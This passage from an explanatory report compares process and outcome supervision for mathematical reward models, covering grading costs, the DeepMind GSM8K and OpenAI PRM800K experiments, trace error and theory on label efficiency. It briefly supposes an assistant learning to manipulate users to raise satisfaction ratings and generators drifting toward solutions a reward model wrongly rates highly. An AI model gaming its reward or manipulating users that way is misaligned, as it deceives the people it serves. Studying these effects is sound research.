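A dataset with as many usable solutions as PRM800K would cost far more if the problems were as hard as those in Hard2Verify. Grading 75,000 solutions at 2.55 hours each, including review, would take about 191,000 hours. Wages would come to $9.6 million at $50 an hour and $19 million at $100. At Mercor's rate for mathematicians, $53 to $74 an hour, they would come to between $10.1 million and $14.2 million. If a supplier paid graders $100 an hour and took Mercor's estimated margin, the laboratory would pay between $27 million and $32 million.

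Finding enough graders would be difficult too. If the 52 annotators who worked on Hard2Verify each graded for 25 hours a week, they would need almost three years to grade all 101,599 of OpenAI's solutions at the Hard2Verify pace. At the PRM800K pace, they would need about six weeks.

A developer could reduce the olympiad total by accepting less reliable labels. Reviews took 63 of the 153 minutes, and skipping them would lower the cost to between $5.6 million and $11.3 million. Whole-proof verdicts might cost even less. The judges in the study by Dekoninck and colleagues needed at most about 22 minutes per reading and 1.1 readings per proof. At that pace, 75,000 verdicts would take about 30,000 hours and cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

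Those judges followed more lenient rules, so the gap between $3 million and $11.3 million doesn't measure the cost of adding step labels to a verdict. Even the verdicts alone would cost several times as much as PRM800K and cover fewer solutions.

### Why harder problems cost so much more

The highest olympiad estimate is about 98 times the lower PRM800K estimate, mostly because grading takes longer. PRM800K took a little over six minutes of grading per usable solution, including work OpenAI set aside, compared with 153 minutes for Hard2Verify. The longer grading time multiplies the cost by about 24, while raising the wage from $25 to $100 multiplies it by four.

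Wages vary more widely if a developer can recruit anywhere. At the $7 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid, the grading for PRM800K would cost about $55,000, less than a tenth of its cost at the $90 US median. The possible saving is smaller for olympiad mathematics because fewer people can do the work. At $20 an hour, the bottom of Mercor's range for India, the olympiad dataset would still cost $3.8 million, nearly ten times the higher PRM800K estimate.

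Time and wages also tend to rise together, because the few people who can follow a long, difficult argument can earn good money elsewhere. In SafeTutors, for example, doctoral students who judged teaching risks earned three times as much as undergraduates who checked scientific facts. Because the formula multiplies time by wages, a problem that takes twice as long and needs a grader who earns 50% more costs three times as much to grade. If graders also disagree more often and the usable share falls from 80% to 60%, the problem costs four times as much instead of three.

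Better-paid graders can save some of this money by working faster. Surge found that people with technical degrees did arithmetic more quickly and made fewer mistakes, even on grade-school problems. A grader who earns $80 an hour and finishes in 30 minutes costs the same as one who earns $40 an hour and takes an hour, and the faster grader's work may need less review. But olympiad-level grading is slow even for experts. The Hard2Verify annotators, most of whom had graduate degrees, averaged 90 minutes on the first grading of a solution.

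## DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of final-answer labels with human feedback on reasoning for problems written in ordinary language. Earlier comparisons had mostly used tasks such as sorting lists of numbers, where a program can generate every correct step. On grade-school word problems, the two kinds of feedback led to almost the same final-answer error. Human feedback on reasoning lowered trace error, but most of the gain came from solutions written by people, and the step labels added little.

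The problems came from GSM8K, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. The best earlier system had a final-answer error of 16.8%. Models have since nearly solved the benchmark, and CodeSOTA's *math benchmarks* lists accuracies of 98% to 99.7% for leading models in March and April 2026. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed 26 of 300 sampled GSM8K questions as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the listed answer to one more. DeepMind's models made enough errors to reveal large differences between methods, but a gap of a percentage point or less on this test means little.

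### Written solutions and step labels

The experiment used human reasoning in two ways. The first was through GSM8K's worked solutions, which people wrote when they created the problems. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on these solutions, training it further to imitate them. They count this as process supervision because the model learns from every line of a solution as well as the answer.

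The second was the 9,856 step labels used to train the process reward model (PRM). Graders produced them by marking the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions to 530 problems.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model almost entirely on final answers. They showed the same base model five worked examples, the only human reasoning it saw, and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. A program kept the solutions with the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. They repeated this for five rounds and used the best resulting model. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

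The outcome reward model (ORM) needed no human graders either. A program compared each final answer with the answer key, and every step of the solution got the result as its label. The ORM trained on 96 sampled solutions to each of 7,118 problems, or about 683,000 solutions, 438 times as many as the graders labelled for the PRM.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers took the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, they weighted each solution's vote by its score and picked the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. The reward model therefore influenced both which answer won and which solution the human graders saw when they measured trace error.

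| How the model was trained | How a solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answers only, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
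| Written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then reinforcement learning with the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

### Little difference in final answers

With majority voting, the model that imitated written solutions had a final-answer error 1.2 points lower than the answers-only model, a difference of about 16 of the 1,319 test problems. Replacing the ORM with the PRM lowered the error by 0.7 points, or about nine problems. Each error rate has a sampling error of roughly one point, so neither gap is good evidence of a real difference. Using either reward model cut the error by about eight points, a far larger effect.

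The labels behind those nine problems were not very expensive. At 4 minutes 38 seconds per reading and $25 an hour, the 2,430 readings for the training set would have cost about $4,700, excluding screening and the researchers' time. But the ORM got nearly the same result using an existing answer key.

The PRM had no clear advantage in two further tests. In the first, the researchers let the system decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. This cut final-answer error with the PRM about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, and error with the ORM by about the same factor. For the answers-only model, the reduction was only threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps it reads are mostly sound, though they did not test this. In the second test, the researchers tested the models on 633 pre-algebra problems from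 MATH, which none of the models had trained on. Final-answer error was 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

Human step labels did outperform one cheaper substitute. An earlier method produced step labels by matching the intermediate numbers in different solutions, and a reward model trained on those labels had a final-answer error of 15.9%, which was worse than the PRM and slightly worse than the ORM.

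### Fewer wrong steps

Trace error varied much more. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The answers-only model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12. The same model wrote the solution about Sam's bread.

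Nearly a fifth of the answers-only model's correct answers came with at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the model that imitated written solutions. When the ORM chose the solutions, the rates fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, leaving the gap about as wide. Using the PRM instead lowered the imitation model's rate to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions out of the 200 that graders read per model.

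The term "process supervision" tends to cover both written solutions and step labels, but these figures separate their effects. Written solutions made a substantial difference and came free with the dataset. DeepMind had to pay graders for the step labels, which added almost nothing measurable once an ORM was available. The PRM's improvement over having no reward model was large, from 11.4% to 3.5%, but a developer with an answer key would have no reason to make that comparison.

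Reinforcement learning with the ORM lowered trace error further, to 5.5%, without human step labels. The model trained directly on right answers had a trace error of 12.4%. The researchers started again from the base model with five examples. From each group of 96 solutions, they kept only the one the ORM scored highest, rather than every solution with the right answer, and they retrained the ORM after each round. This closed more than three quarters of the gap between the answers-only model and the one that used both written solutions and step labels.

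When the researchers started from the model that imitated written solutions, reinforcement learning with the PRM did no better than with the ORM. The PRM may have been at a disadvantage because it chose one step at a time from 96 candidates, while the ORM chose among whole solutions. In separate tests, choosing step by step had raised the PRM's final-answer error by about a percentage point, often because all 96 candidates for a step contained the same mistake.

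A lower trace error matters most when someone, such as a pupil, will read the working. A tutoring company can automatically discard solutions that disagree with its answer key, but the rest can still contain bad working. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues measured trace error separately from final-answer error. They recommend final-answer feedback where the answer is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback elsewhere.

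### How an answer-trained model learned to judge steps

The ORM's effect on trace error is surprising because its training labels didn't show which steps were wrong. The researchers compared its predictions with human step labels and final-answer labels on 913 steps from 162 solutions. The predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, which the ORM had been trained to predict, only 77% of the time.

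Part of this gap arises because an ORM scores each step without seeing the later ones. Suppose a five-step solution first goes wrong in step 4 and ends with the wrong answer. The final-answer label marks all five steps incorrect, while the step labels mark the first three correct. The ORM will probably rate step 2 highly, which agrees with the step label but not with the final-answer label.

But the ORM also agreed more with the step labels than with the final-answer labels on the last step, where it had the whole solution as input. The two labels can differ there only if a solution reached the right answer through a wrong step. The ORM must therefore have marked more than half of these solutions as wrong, even though the final-answer labels counted them as correct. The sample is small, since the 162 solutions probably included only a few of this kind.

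Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. The ORM scores solutions without access to the answer key, so to judge whether Sam was 55 crates short, it would have to solve the problem internally or check whether the written steps made sense. The trace-error results support this explanation. Graders measured trace error only on solutions with the right answer, so the ORM could not have lowered it just by picking more right answers.

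The researchers warned that the effect might be specific to mathematics. It may depend on how much harder it is for a model to compute an answer without written steps. It also depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers, which makes final-answer labels a fair guide to the reasoning. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result. For instance, if an assistant learns from users' satisfaction ratings, manipulating users may raise its score, and a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour manipulation. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similarly qualified suggestion that outcome signals in mathematics can approximate intermediate labels "under certain conditions".

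### Flawed reasoning on harder problems

Even within mathematics, the link between wrong steps and wrong answers weakens as problems get harder. On the olympiad problems that Zheng and colleagues studied, about half of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step, so an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on such solutions would often learn from flawed reasoning labeled "correct."

Later results suggest that choosing solutions with a reward model is a less dependable way to reduce flawed reasoning on harder problems. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check correct-answer solutions from Llama and Qwen models on competition problems. Their measure is close to trace error, but annotators could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer. They used an ORM to choose among whole solutions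 and a PRM to guide searches through possible steps. Neither approach significantly reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning, so DeepMind's drop from 11.4% to 4.4% can't be assumed for harder problems. The experiment doesn't show which kind of label is better, because it used existing reward models that differed in more than their labels.

Training on answers alone still leaves flawed reasoning in newer models. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model, rewarding one for right answers and the other for reasoning that met criteria written for each problem. The second copy produced 71% fewer "Miracle Steps" (50 instead of 175), their term for sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation. It made more errors that did not affect the answer (118 instead of 67), which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

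They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that the answer-trained model had only ever got right through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. These questions were chosen to expose the problem, so the rates would be lower on ordinary ones. In the training experiment, another AI model gave the feedback on reasoning, which suggests that developers who want the kind of feedback step labels provide don't necessarily need people to supply it.

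### Two ways to count the labels

DeepMind's study has been described as showing both that outcome supervision needs less labelling and that process supervision does. Uesato and colleagues say that training on answers takes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human supervision per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. Lightman and colleagues, summarising the same study, say that process supervision reached similar error rates "with less data".

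The first statement concerns the text that people had to supply to train the language model. The answers to 7,118 questions come to between 7,000 and 28,000 tokens, while written solutions of 200 tokens each would come to about 1.4 million. The second statement presumably refers to the number of solutions used to train the reward models, 1,560 for the PRM and about 683,000 for the ORM. Both counts are right, but only the first is close to a measure of human work, because a program graded all of the ORM's solutions.

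The second count also leaves out most of the PRM's training data. Because the human-graded dataset was so small, the researchers started the PRM from the ORM's parameters, the numerical values the ORM had learned in training, and then adjusted them gently using the step labels. The ORM had itself started from the model that imitated written solutions. The PRM therefore benefited from all the written solutions and all 683,000 program-graded ones before its training on step labels began. The study can show what 1,560 graded solutions add to an ORM, but not that they could replace one.

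### The limits of 1,560 graded solutions

That starting point makes the small gap between the two reward models harder to interpret. The PRM may have matched the ORM because step labels are very informative, or because it was still mostly an ORM. Training a PRM without the ORM's parameters would have helped distinguish these explanations, although 1,560 solutions may have been too few to train it well.

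The comparison is further complicated by the choice of problems. The researchers paid for grading only on problems where the model's majority answer was wrong, while the ORM's training set covered easy and hard problems alike. The graders' labels therefore covered mistakes the model was making and were probably more useful than average. A developer who graded randomly chosen solutions might get less from the same number of labels.

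The reinforcement learning results have a different weakness. After five rounds, the researchers kept the version with the lowest final-answer error on the test set. This selection makes the reported error slightly lower than it would be on new problems. It affects the answers-only model and the later reinforcement learning models, but not the model that only imitated written solutions.

Trace error is the least certain measurement, because the two graders often disagreed about whether a solution with a correct final answer contained a mistake (Cohen's kappa was 0.34). The reported rates average their judgements. For the answers-only model with majority voting, both graders found a mistake in 7.9% of solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. For written solutions, the same two figures were 4.8% and 18.0%. Written solutions had a lower error rate by either standard, so that finding is fairly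 secure. The figures were 0.6% and 8.3% for the ORM and 0.5% and 6.5% for the PRM, so the PRM's lead almost disappears if both graders have to agree.

Some of the recorded mistakes were not mistakes in reasoning. The researchers published five randomly chosen trace errors from the answers-only model and disagreed with the grader about one of them, where the grader had marked a step incorrect because of a blank line before the final answer.

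DeepMind's comparison also used too few graded solutions to show whether the PRM would have kept improving with more. OpenAI's training set had about 48 times as many, and its problems were hard enough that a reward model could help much more.

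## OpenAI's comparison on competition problems

In 2023, OpenAI's researchers made a similar comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels, and this time the process reward model (PRM) was clearly better. It picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model (ORM) trained on more than ten times as many solutions. But the two training sets differed in several ways, so the researchers could not tell how much of the lead came from the step labels. To find out, they ran a second, smaller experiment in which only the labels changed.

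### The large experiment

The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems ranging from pre-algebra to simple calculus. When the dataset appeared, the best model solved 6.9% of them, Lightman said in the 2023 talk, and Google's Minerva later reached 50.3%. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a ranking on 500 of the problems, put Gemini 3 Pro first in January 2026, with 96.4%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on them. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 don't report a score on such a test.

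Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned all their large models from the base version of GPT-4. One of these, the generator, wrote every solution. The researchers first trained all the models on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, which made them better at reasoning about math. They then taught the generator to put each step on a new line. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions for each test problem. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer.

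The researchers trained the PRM on the roughly 75,000 usable solutions in PRM800K, which cover about 12,000 problems. To get that many training problems, they moved 4,500 out of MATH's official test set, leaving 500 for testing. They trained the ORM on 100 program-graded solutions per problem, or about 1.2 million in total if it used the same 12,000 problems.

The table gives the results and those from a second test on questions from recent US exams. In that test, the reward models chose among 100 solutions per question.

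| Test | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All four exams | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On MATH, the PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM. Each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the lead is probably real, but it could be a few points larger or smaller. The ORM solved only 14 more problems than a simple majority vote, and it did worse than the vote on the three AP exams. The individual exams are short, but over all 234 questions the PRM got about 21 more right than the ORM.

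The PRM was ahead at every sample size, and its lead grew with the number of solutions it could choose from. Lightman described how this might happen on a hard trigonometry problem, where the generator could make an algebra mistake in 99 solutions and avoid it in one. A good reward model can pick out the one correct solution, while a majority vote will usually miss it. Larger samples contain more of these rare solutions, but they also contain more wrong ones that a weaker reward model could score too highly. Letting the generator use tools such as a calculator had not raised the score above 78%, which Lightman said was because the PRM was already good at catching arithmetic mistakes.

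The PRM's advantage may depend on how it combines its step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which penalises long solutions. Ten steps scored at 0.98 each give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. *SPARE* (2025), a study of automatic step labels, found that a PRM sometimes fell behind an ORM when the researchers multiplied the scores or took the lowest one. Using the last step's score worked best. A developer who gets step labels from another source can't assume OpenAI's scoring method will work equally well.

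### Two mismatched training sets

Lightman and colleagues warn that the two training sets are not directly comparable. The ORM's set had about 16 times as many solutions, but the PRM's solutions were better chosen, because the researchers had mostly shown graders wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. The ORM learned from ordinary samples, many of which presumably contained obvious mistakes or no mistakes.

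Training both models on the PRM800K solutions would not have fixed this. Only 13% of the solutions from the main phase of grading reached the right answer, so an ORM trained on them could have scored well in training by marking nearly every solution as incorrect. The researchers tried adding ordinary samples to balance the data, but the resulting ORM was no better than the one they already had.

Unlike the step labels, the ORM's labels also rewarded lucky solutions, which may have made up a substantial share of its positive examples.

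Lightman and colleagues describe each reward model as their best attempt with one form of supervision, which makes the comparison useful to a developer deciding what to buy. By the earlier estimate, a few hundred thousand dollars in grading wages bought an improvement of 5.8 percentage points over a free alternative. But OpenAI could afford to collect the human labels only once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap would vary if another team repeated it.

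### Simulated graders

Having people grade the same solutions in several different ways would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM in their place. They trained a set of small reward models, starting from base models that had needed about 200 times less computing to pretrain than GPT-4. The procedure had five steps:

1. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each training problem.
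2. The large PRM judged every step. As Lightman and colleagues explain in an appendix, a step counted as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.
3. The researchers labelled the same solutions in three ways. The first used the PRM's step labels up to the first error. The second used one verdict per solution, "correct" only if every step had passed. The third used a program that checked the final answer.
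4. They trained a separate small reward model on each set of labels, and repeated the training with three random seeds.
5. Each reward model then chose among 500 new solutions to each test problem, and a program checked the final answer of its choice.

The table shows how the three kinds of label would treat three solutions.

| Solution | Step labels | PRM's verdict on the whole | Final-answer check |
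|---|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout, right answer | Every step correct | Correct | Correct |
| First error in step 4, wrong answer | Steps 1–3 correct, step 4 incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| First error in step 4, right answer | Steps 1–3 correct, step 4 incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row, where the final-answer check rewards correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Any gap between the two ORMs therefore shows the effect of rewarding such solutions. The step labels and the PRM's verdicts mark the same solutions as flawed, but only the step labels show where the first error is, so a gap between the PRM and the ORM trained on those verdicts shows the value of locating the error.

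Lightman and colleagues found that the PRM performed best at every training-set size, and that the ORM trained on labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than the one trained on final answers. Part of the PRM's lead in the small experiment, and probably in the large one, therefore arises because checking final answers accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

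The researchers regard the ORM trained on whole-solution verdicts as the more relevant comparison, because they think lucky answers are unusually common in MATH, but they leave the choice to readers. When the question is cost, the right comparison depends on whether the developer has an answer key. If so, the alternative to step grading is the final-answer check, and both gaps count in favour of step labels. If not, the alternative is a human verdict on the whole solution, so only the second gap is relevant. Step labels then bring a smaller benefit, but they also add less cost.

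Using the large PRM to simulate human graders weakens both comparisons, because its mistakes are likely to differ from theirs. It may also be more consistent than a group of graders, and its judgements might be easier for a small PRM to learn than a person's. Lightman acknowledged in the talk that the small experiment mostly distilled what GPT-4 had learned into smaller models. The small experiment isolates the effect of the label type more cleanly than the large one does, but the gaps could be larger or smaller with human graders.

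### Whether more outcome data would close the gap

Lightman and colleagues plotted each small reward model's score against the number of labelled solutions per problem, on a logarithmic axis from 1 to 200. The scores lie between about 25% and 60%. A horizontal line drawn from one curve to another shows how many outcome-labelled solutions give the same score as a given number of step-labelled ones.

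Throughout this range, an ORM needed more labelled solutions than a PRM to reach the same score, and 200 outcome-labelled solutions per problem didn't match 200 step-labelled ones. Lightman and colleagues don't calculate an exchange rate between the two kinds of supervision. They say only that, on this trend, a small amount of process supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision give similar results.

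In the large experiment, the ORM did worse than the PRM even though it had 100 graded solutions per problem and the PRM had about six. Replacing one solution graded by a person would therefore take more than roughly 16 graded by a program. Part of the PRM's advantage came from choosing which solutions people graded. In the small experiment, this selection made each graded solution worth about 2.6 ordinary ones. At that rate, the PRM's 75,000 solutions would be worth about 195,000 ordinary ones, which would lower the minimum to about six. This assumes that a gain measured on small models also holds for GPT-4.

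Because program-checked labels are so cheap, it matters more whether the ORM could eventually match the PRM. Lightman asked in the talk whether an ORM trained on "infinite data" would perform as well as the PRM. A gap remains after correcting for lucky solutions. Lightman attributed it to the denser feedback in step labels and thought it "maybe could be closed with a lot more data."

A final-answer label on a ten-step solution can take two values, while a first-error label can take eleven, one for each step where the first error could occur and one for a solution with no errors. An ORM's training labels show only that a solution is wrong, so it has to learn which steps cause failures from many solutions, some of which share steps. If solutions containing a certain algebraic move nearly always fail, the ORM can learn to score that move lower even though no one marked it as wrong. A PRM can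 learn the same thing from far fewer examples because its labels identify the first wrong step.

More data would not reduce the share of lucky solutions in the ORM's training set. These solutions might not lower its score on OpenAI's test, because the test also counts lucky answers as correct. An ORM that predicted final answers perfectly would choose a right answer whenever the sample contained one. But it could still choose solutions with bad working, and OpenAI's scores would not show this because the researchers didn't measure trace error.

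### Showing graders convincing mistakes

The 2.6-fold gain came from a separate part of the small experiment. The researchers trained a small PRM on one solution to each problem, then used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. For a training set with ten solutions per problem, for example, they took the eight highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, then the two highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong. The large PRM labelled all ten, and the researchers trained a new small PRM on the labels.

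Convincing mistakes teach a reward model more than obvious blunders, which it would probably have given a low score already.

Lightman and colleagues fitted lines to the results with and without this selection, compared the slopes, and estimated that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. In the talk, Lightman called the selected version "a little bit better, but not a lot better." Both descriptions can be right because performance rose slowly with the amount of data, so a developer would have needed a lot more unselected data to gain even a few points.

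The estimate is approximate. On a logarithmic axis, the saving is constant only if the two lines are parallel; otherwise it changes with the size of the dataset. The selected data also did slightly worse than the trend at 200 solutions per problem. The researchers suggest that taking 200 solutions from a pool of 1,000 left too little variety.

At the only recorded grading time, wages for PRM800K came to between $196,000 and $393,000. If the estimate held for this dataset, reaching the same performance with randomly chosen solutions would have cost about 2.6 times as much, or between $510,000 and $1 million. The real saving was probably smaller, because convincing mistakes presumably take longer to find. If each selected solution took 50% longer to grade, selection would cut grading costs by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.6. Recruiting and testing the graders would cost the same either way.

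OpenAI's own procedure may not have achieved this gain. During the human grading, the team retrained the PRM several times and used each new version to select more solutions. When the team tried retraining the selector in the small experiment, the process was unstable, and the resulting reward models were no better than those produced with a selector trained once. The team could not find the cause, and repeating the test with human graders would have been too expensive.

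This saving also depends on an answer key, because a program has to identify the wrong solutions before anyone grades them. For proofs, a developer could show graders the solutions that a PRM rates highly, but many of those might be correct. Human step grading therefore becomes cheaper on the problems where final answers are cheapest to check.

Later work reduced the number of step labels by changing the reward model. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a PRM that writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it. It was trained on only 8,000 step labels, yet it scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than conventional PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many. That is a far larger reduction than OpenAI got from selecting which solutions to label, although the new PRM started from a model that could already reason well.

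### Reinforcement learning

Both OpenAI experiments used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, in which the generator trains on the reward model's scores. That puts different demands on a reward model, because a generator in training can drift towards solutions that the reward model wrongly rates highly, which a fixed generator cannot do. The generator also needs useful feedback on its ordinary attempts, not just on the best of 1,860.

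Outcome labels may be more valuable in these other settings than OpenAI's test could show. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trained reward models on a mixture of step and outcome labels, keeping the step labels fixed while increasing the outcome data ninefold. Accuracy rose from about 69% to over 72% in beam search, which extends the most promising partial solutions, and from 63.2% to 65.8% in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N results hardly changed. If the same were true of OpenAI's models, a best-of-N test would miss some of the benefit of cheap outcome labels.

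Direct comparisons in reinforcement learning are less consistent. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small model trained with step rewards solved 63.7% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 53.8% for outcome rewards and 33.1% before training. But a mixture of 90% outcome reward and 10% step reward reached 49.3%, less than outcome reward alone. Adding a little step reward should not have hurt if step rewards were simply more informative, so some of these differences may come from tuning or chance. On the same benchmark, DeepMind's much larger model did about equally well with either kind of reward model.

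### Why DeepMind found so little difference

Lightman and colleagues identify three main differences between their study and DeepMind's: a more capable model, harder problems and many more step labels. They doubt that the more capable model is necessary, since their small reward models also did better with step labels. They attribute the different results mainly to the amount of supervision. DeepMind compared a little process supervision with a lot of outcome supervision. OpenAI's curves suggest that the two should perform about equally, and that the PRM would have done better with more step labels.

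The difference in quantity is large. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had human-graded solutions to 530 problems, about 7% of their training set, while OpenAI had them for about 12,000. DeepMind's ORM trained on 438 times as many solutions as the graders labelled for its PRM, compared with about 16 times at OpenAI. DeepMind's PRM cut final-answer error by about 5% relative to the ORM (from 14.8% to 14.1%), compared with 21% at OpenAI (from 27.6% to 21.8%).

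But OpenAI's curves don't extend down to the amount of step grading that DeepMind had. Even one solution for each of 12,000 problems is nearly eight times DeepMind's 1,560. DeepMind's PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so its near-tie with the ORM doesn't show what a small set of step labels can do alone. Scale can still explain the near-tie, because 1,560 solutions may have been too few to change the ORM much.

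The difficulty of the problems could also explain some of the disagreement. Right answers with wrong steps are much rarer on GSM8K than on MATH (3.5% and 18.8% in the solutions that Zheng and colleagues examined), so final-answer labels are a better guide to the reasoning on GSM8K. That would shrink the first of the two gaps in OpenAI's small experiment, regardless of how many step labels the PRM had.

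The two teams also chose solutions differently. DeepMind sampled 96 solutions per problem and combined the reward model's scores with a vote on the answer, while OpenAI took the single highest-scoring solution out of 1,860. OpenAI's gap was narrower with smaller samples, so some of the difference between the studies may come from how many solutions the reward models scored. Neither team ran a test on GSM8K with tens of thousands of step-graded solutions, which would show how much of the difference comes from the number of labels.

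## How many outcome labels can replace a step label

For a ten-step solution, a first-error label carries about 1.6 to 12 times as much information as a right-or-wrong verdict, depending on how often the model succeeds. Statistical theory gives a far wider range, from no difference to millions of outcome labels for one step label. Several experiments have reduced the need for human step labels, mostly by relying on what a language model has already learned.

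### Counting the information

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes first-error labels as the usual training data for a PRM. On a ten-step solution, such a label has eleven possible values. It carries the most information when all eleven are equally likely, which is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit, the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

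Both figures fall when the result is predictable. If 95% of solutions fail and the first error is equally likely to be in any step, the verdict is nearly always "wrong" and carries only 0.29 bits on average, while the first-error label still carries 3.44 bits. The table shows how the ratio changes with the model's success rate.

| Solutions with no errors | Bits in a verdict | Bits in a first-error label | Ratio |
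|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.44 | 12 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1.6 |

If the developer already has an answer key, a grader who reads a ten-step solution with a wrong answer adds only the location of the first error, which is worth up to 3.32 bits. A first-error label on a ten-step solution with the right answer adds less, about 1.3 bits at the 19% rate of flawed reasoning that ProcessBench's experts found on MATH. This fits OpenAI's decision to show graders mostly wrong-answer solutions.

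The number of bits in a label limits how much a reward model can learn from it, but doesn't measure the label's value for training. If a grader picked one of the eleven results at random, the labels would have the full 3.46 bits of variety but would be useless. Accurate labels can also add little, for example when the reward model would have predicted them anyway or when the mistake never recurs.

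### The theoretical case for outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome supervision can require only polynomially more data than process supervision, meaning the extra data grows as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

In the setting Jia and colleagues study, every step of a solution earns a reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A developer has a fixed collection of solutions from one model and wants to use it to train a better model. Under process supervision the developer sees the reward for each step, and under outcome supervision only the total. Jia and colleagues fill in the missing step rewards by fitting a function whose step scores add up to the observed totals. Any training method designed for step rewards can then use these scores.

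The function might overrate one step by 0.5 and underrate another by 0.5, and still get the total right. The proof limits this problem by using solutions that pass through the same intermediate state. Suppose solutions can reach a state by step A or B and leave it by step C or D, and the data include all four combinations. If the function overrates A by 0.5 and underrates C by 0.5, the total for A and C is right, but the total for B and C is wrong unless the function also overrates B by 0.5. If every total is right, the errors cancel on every route and do no harm.

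This argument needs the original data to cover the steps that the new model will take. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by a number C, the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a step from a given state and how often the old one did. If the new model doubles the frequency of one option at each of ten steps, C can be as low as 2, even though a particular ten-step solution becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common. Simpler analyses depend on the larger ratio. With n outcome-labelled solutions of H steps, the theorem limits the error in the new model's estimated reward to the order of

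**H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) ÷ n)**

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. To keep the error constant as solutions get longer, n must grow with H³. Standard methods that use step rewards also need data in proportion to C, so the extra cost of outcome supervision is the power of H. For ten steps, H³ is 1,000. The actual requirement may be much lower, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether these factors can be removed. A developer with an answer key might tolerate a thousandfold increase in labels, but one who pays people for verdicts could not.

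The guarantee is weakest for written solutions. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions that begin differently never reach the same state, and C becomes the much larger ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that work token by token. The theorem also requires the outcome to be the true sum of the step rewards. Sam's bread solution gets full marks for its final answer despite its wrong steps, so its final-answer label isn't the sum of any accurate set of step labels.

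The theorem covers only data collected in advance. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to models that collect data as they learn, and again find that with good coverage, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data. But outcome labels can be a poor substitute for step labels even when solutions are very short. They construct two-step problems where the reward depends on d features and outcome supervision needs a number of attempts exponential in d, while step rewards need only about d² for a given accuracy.

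### How early mistakes fade from the outcome

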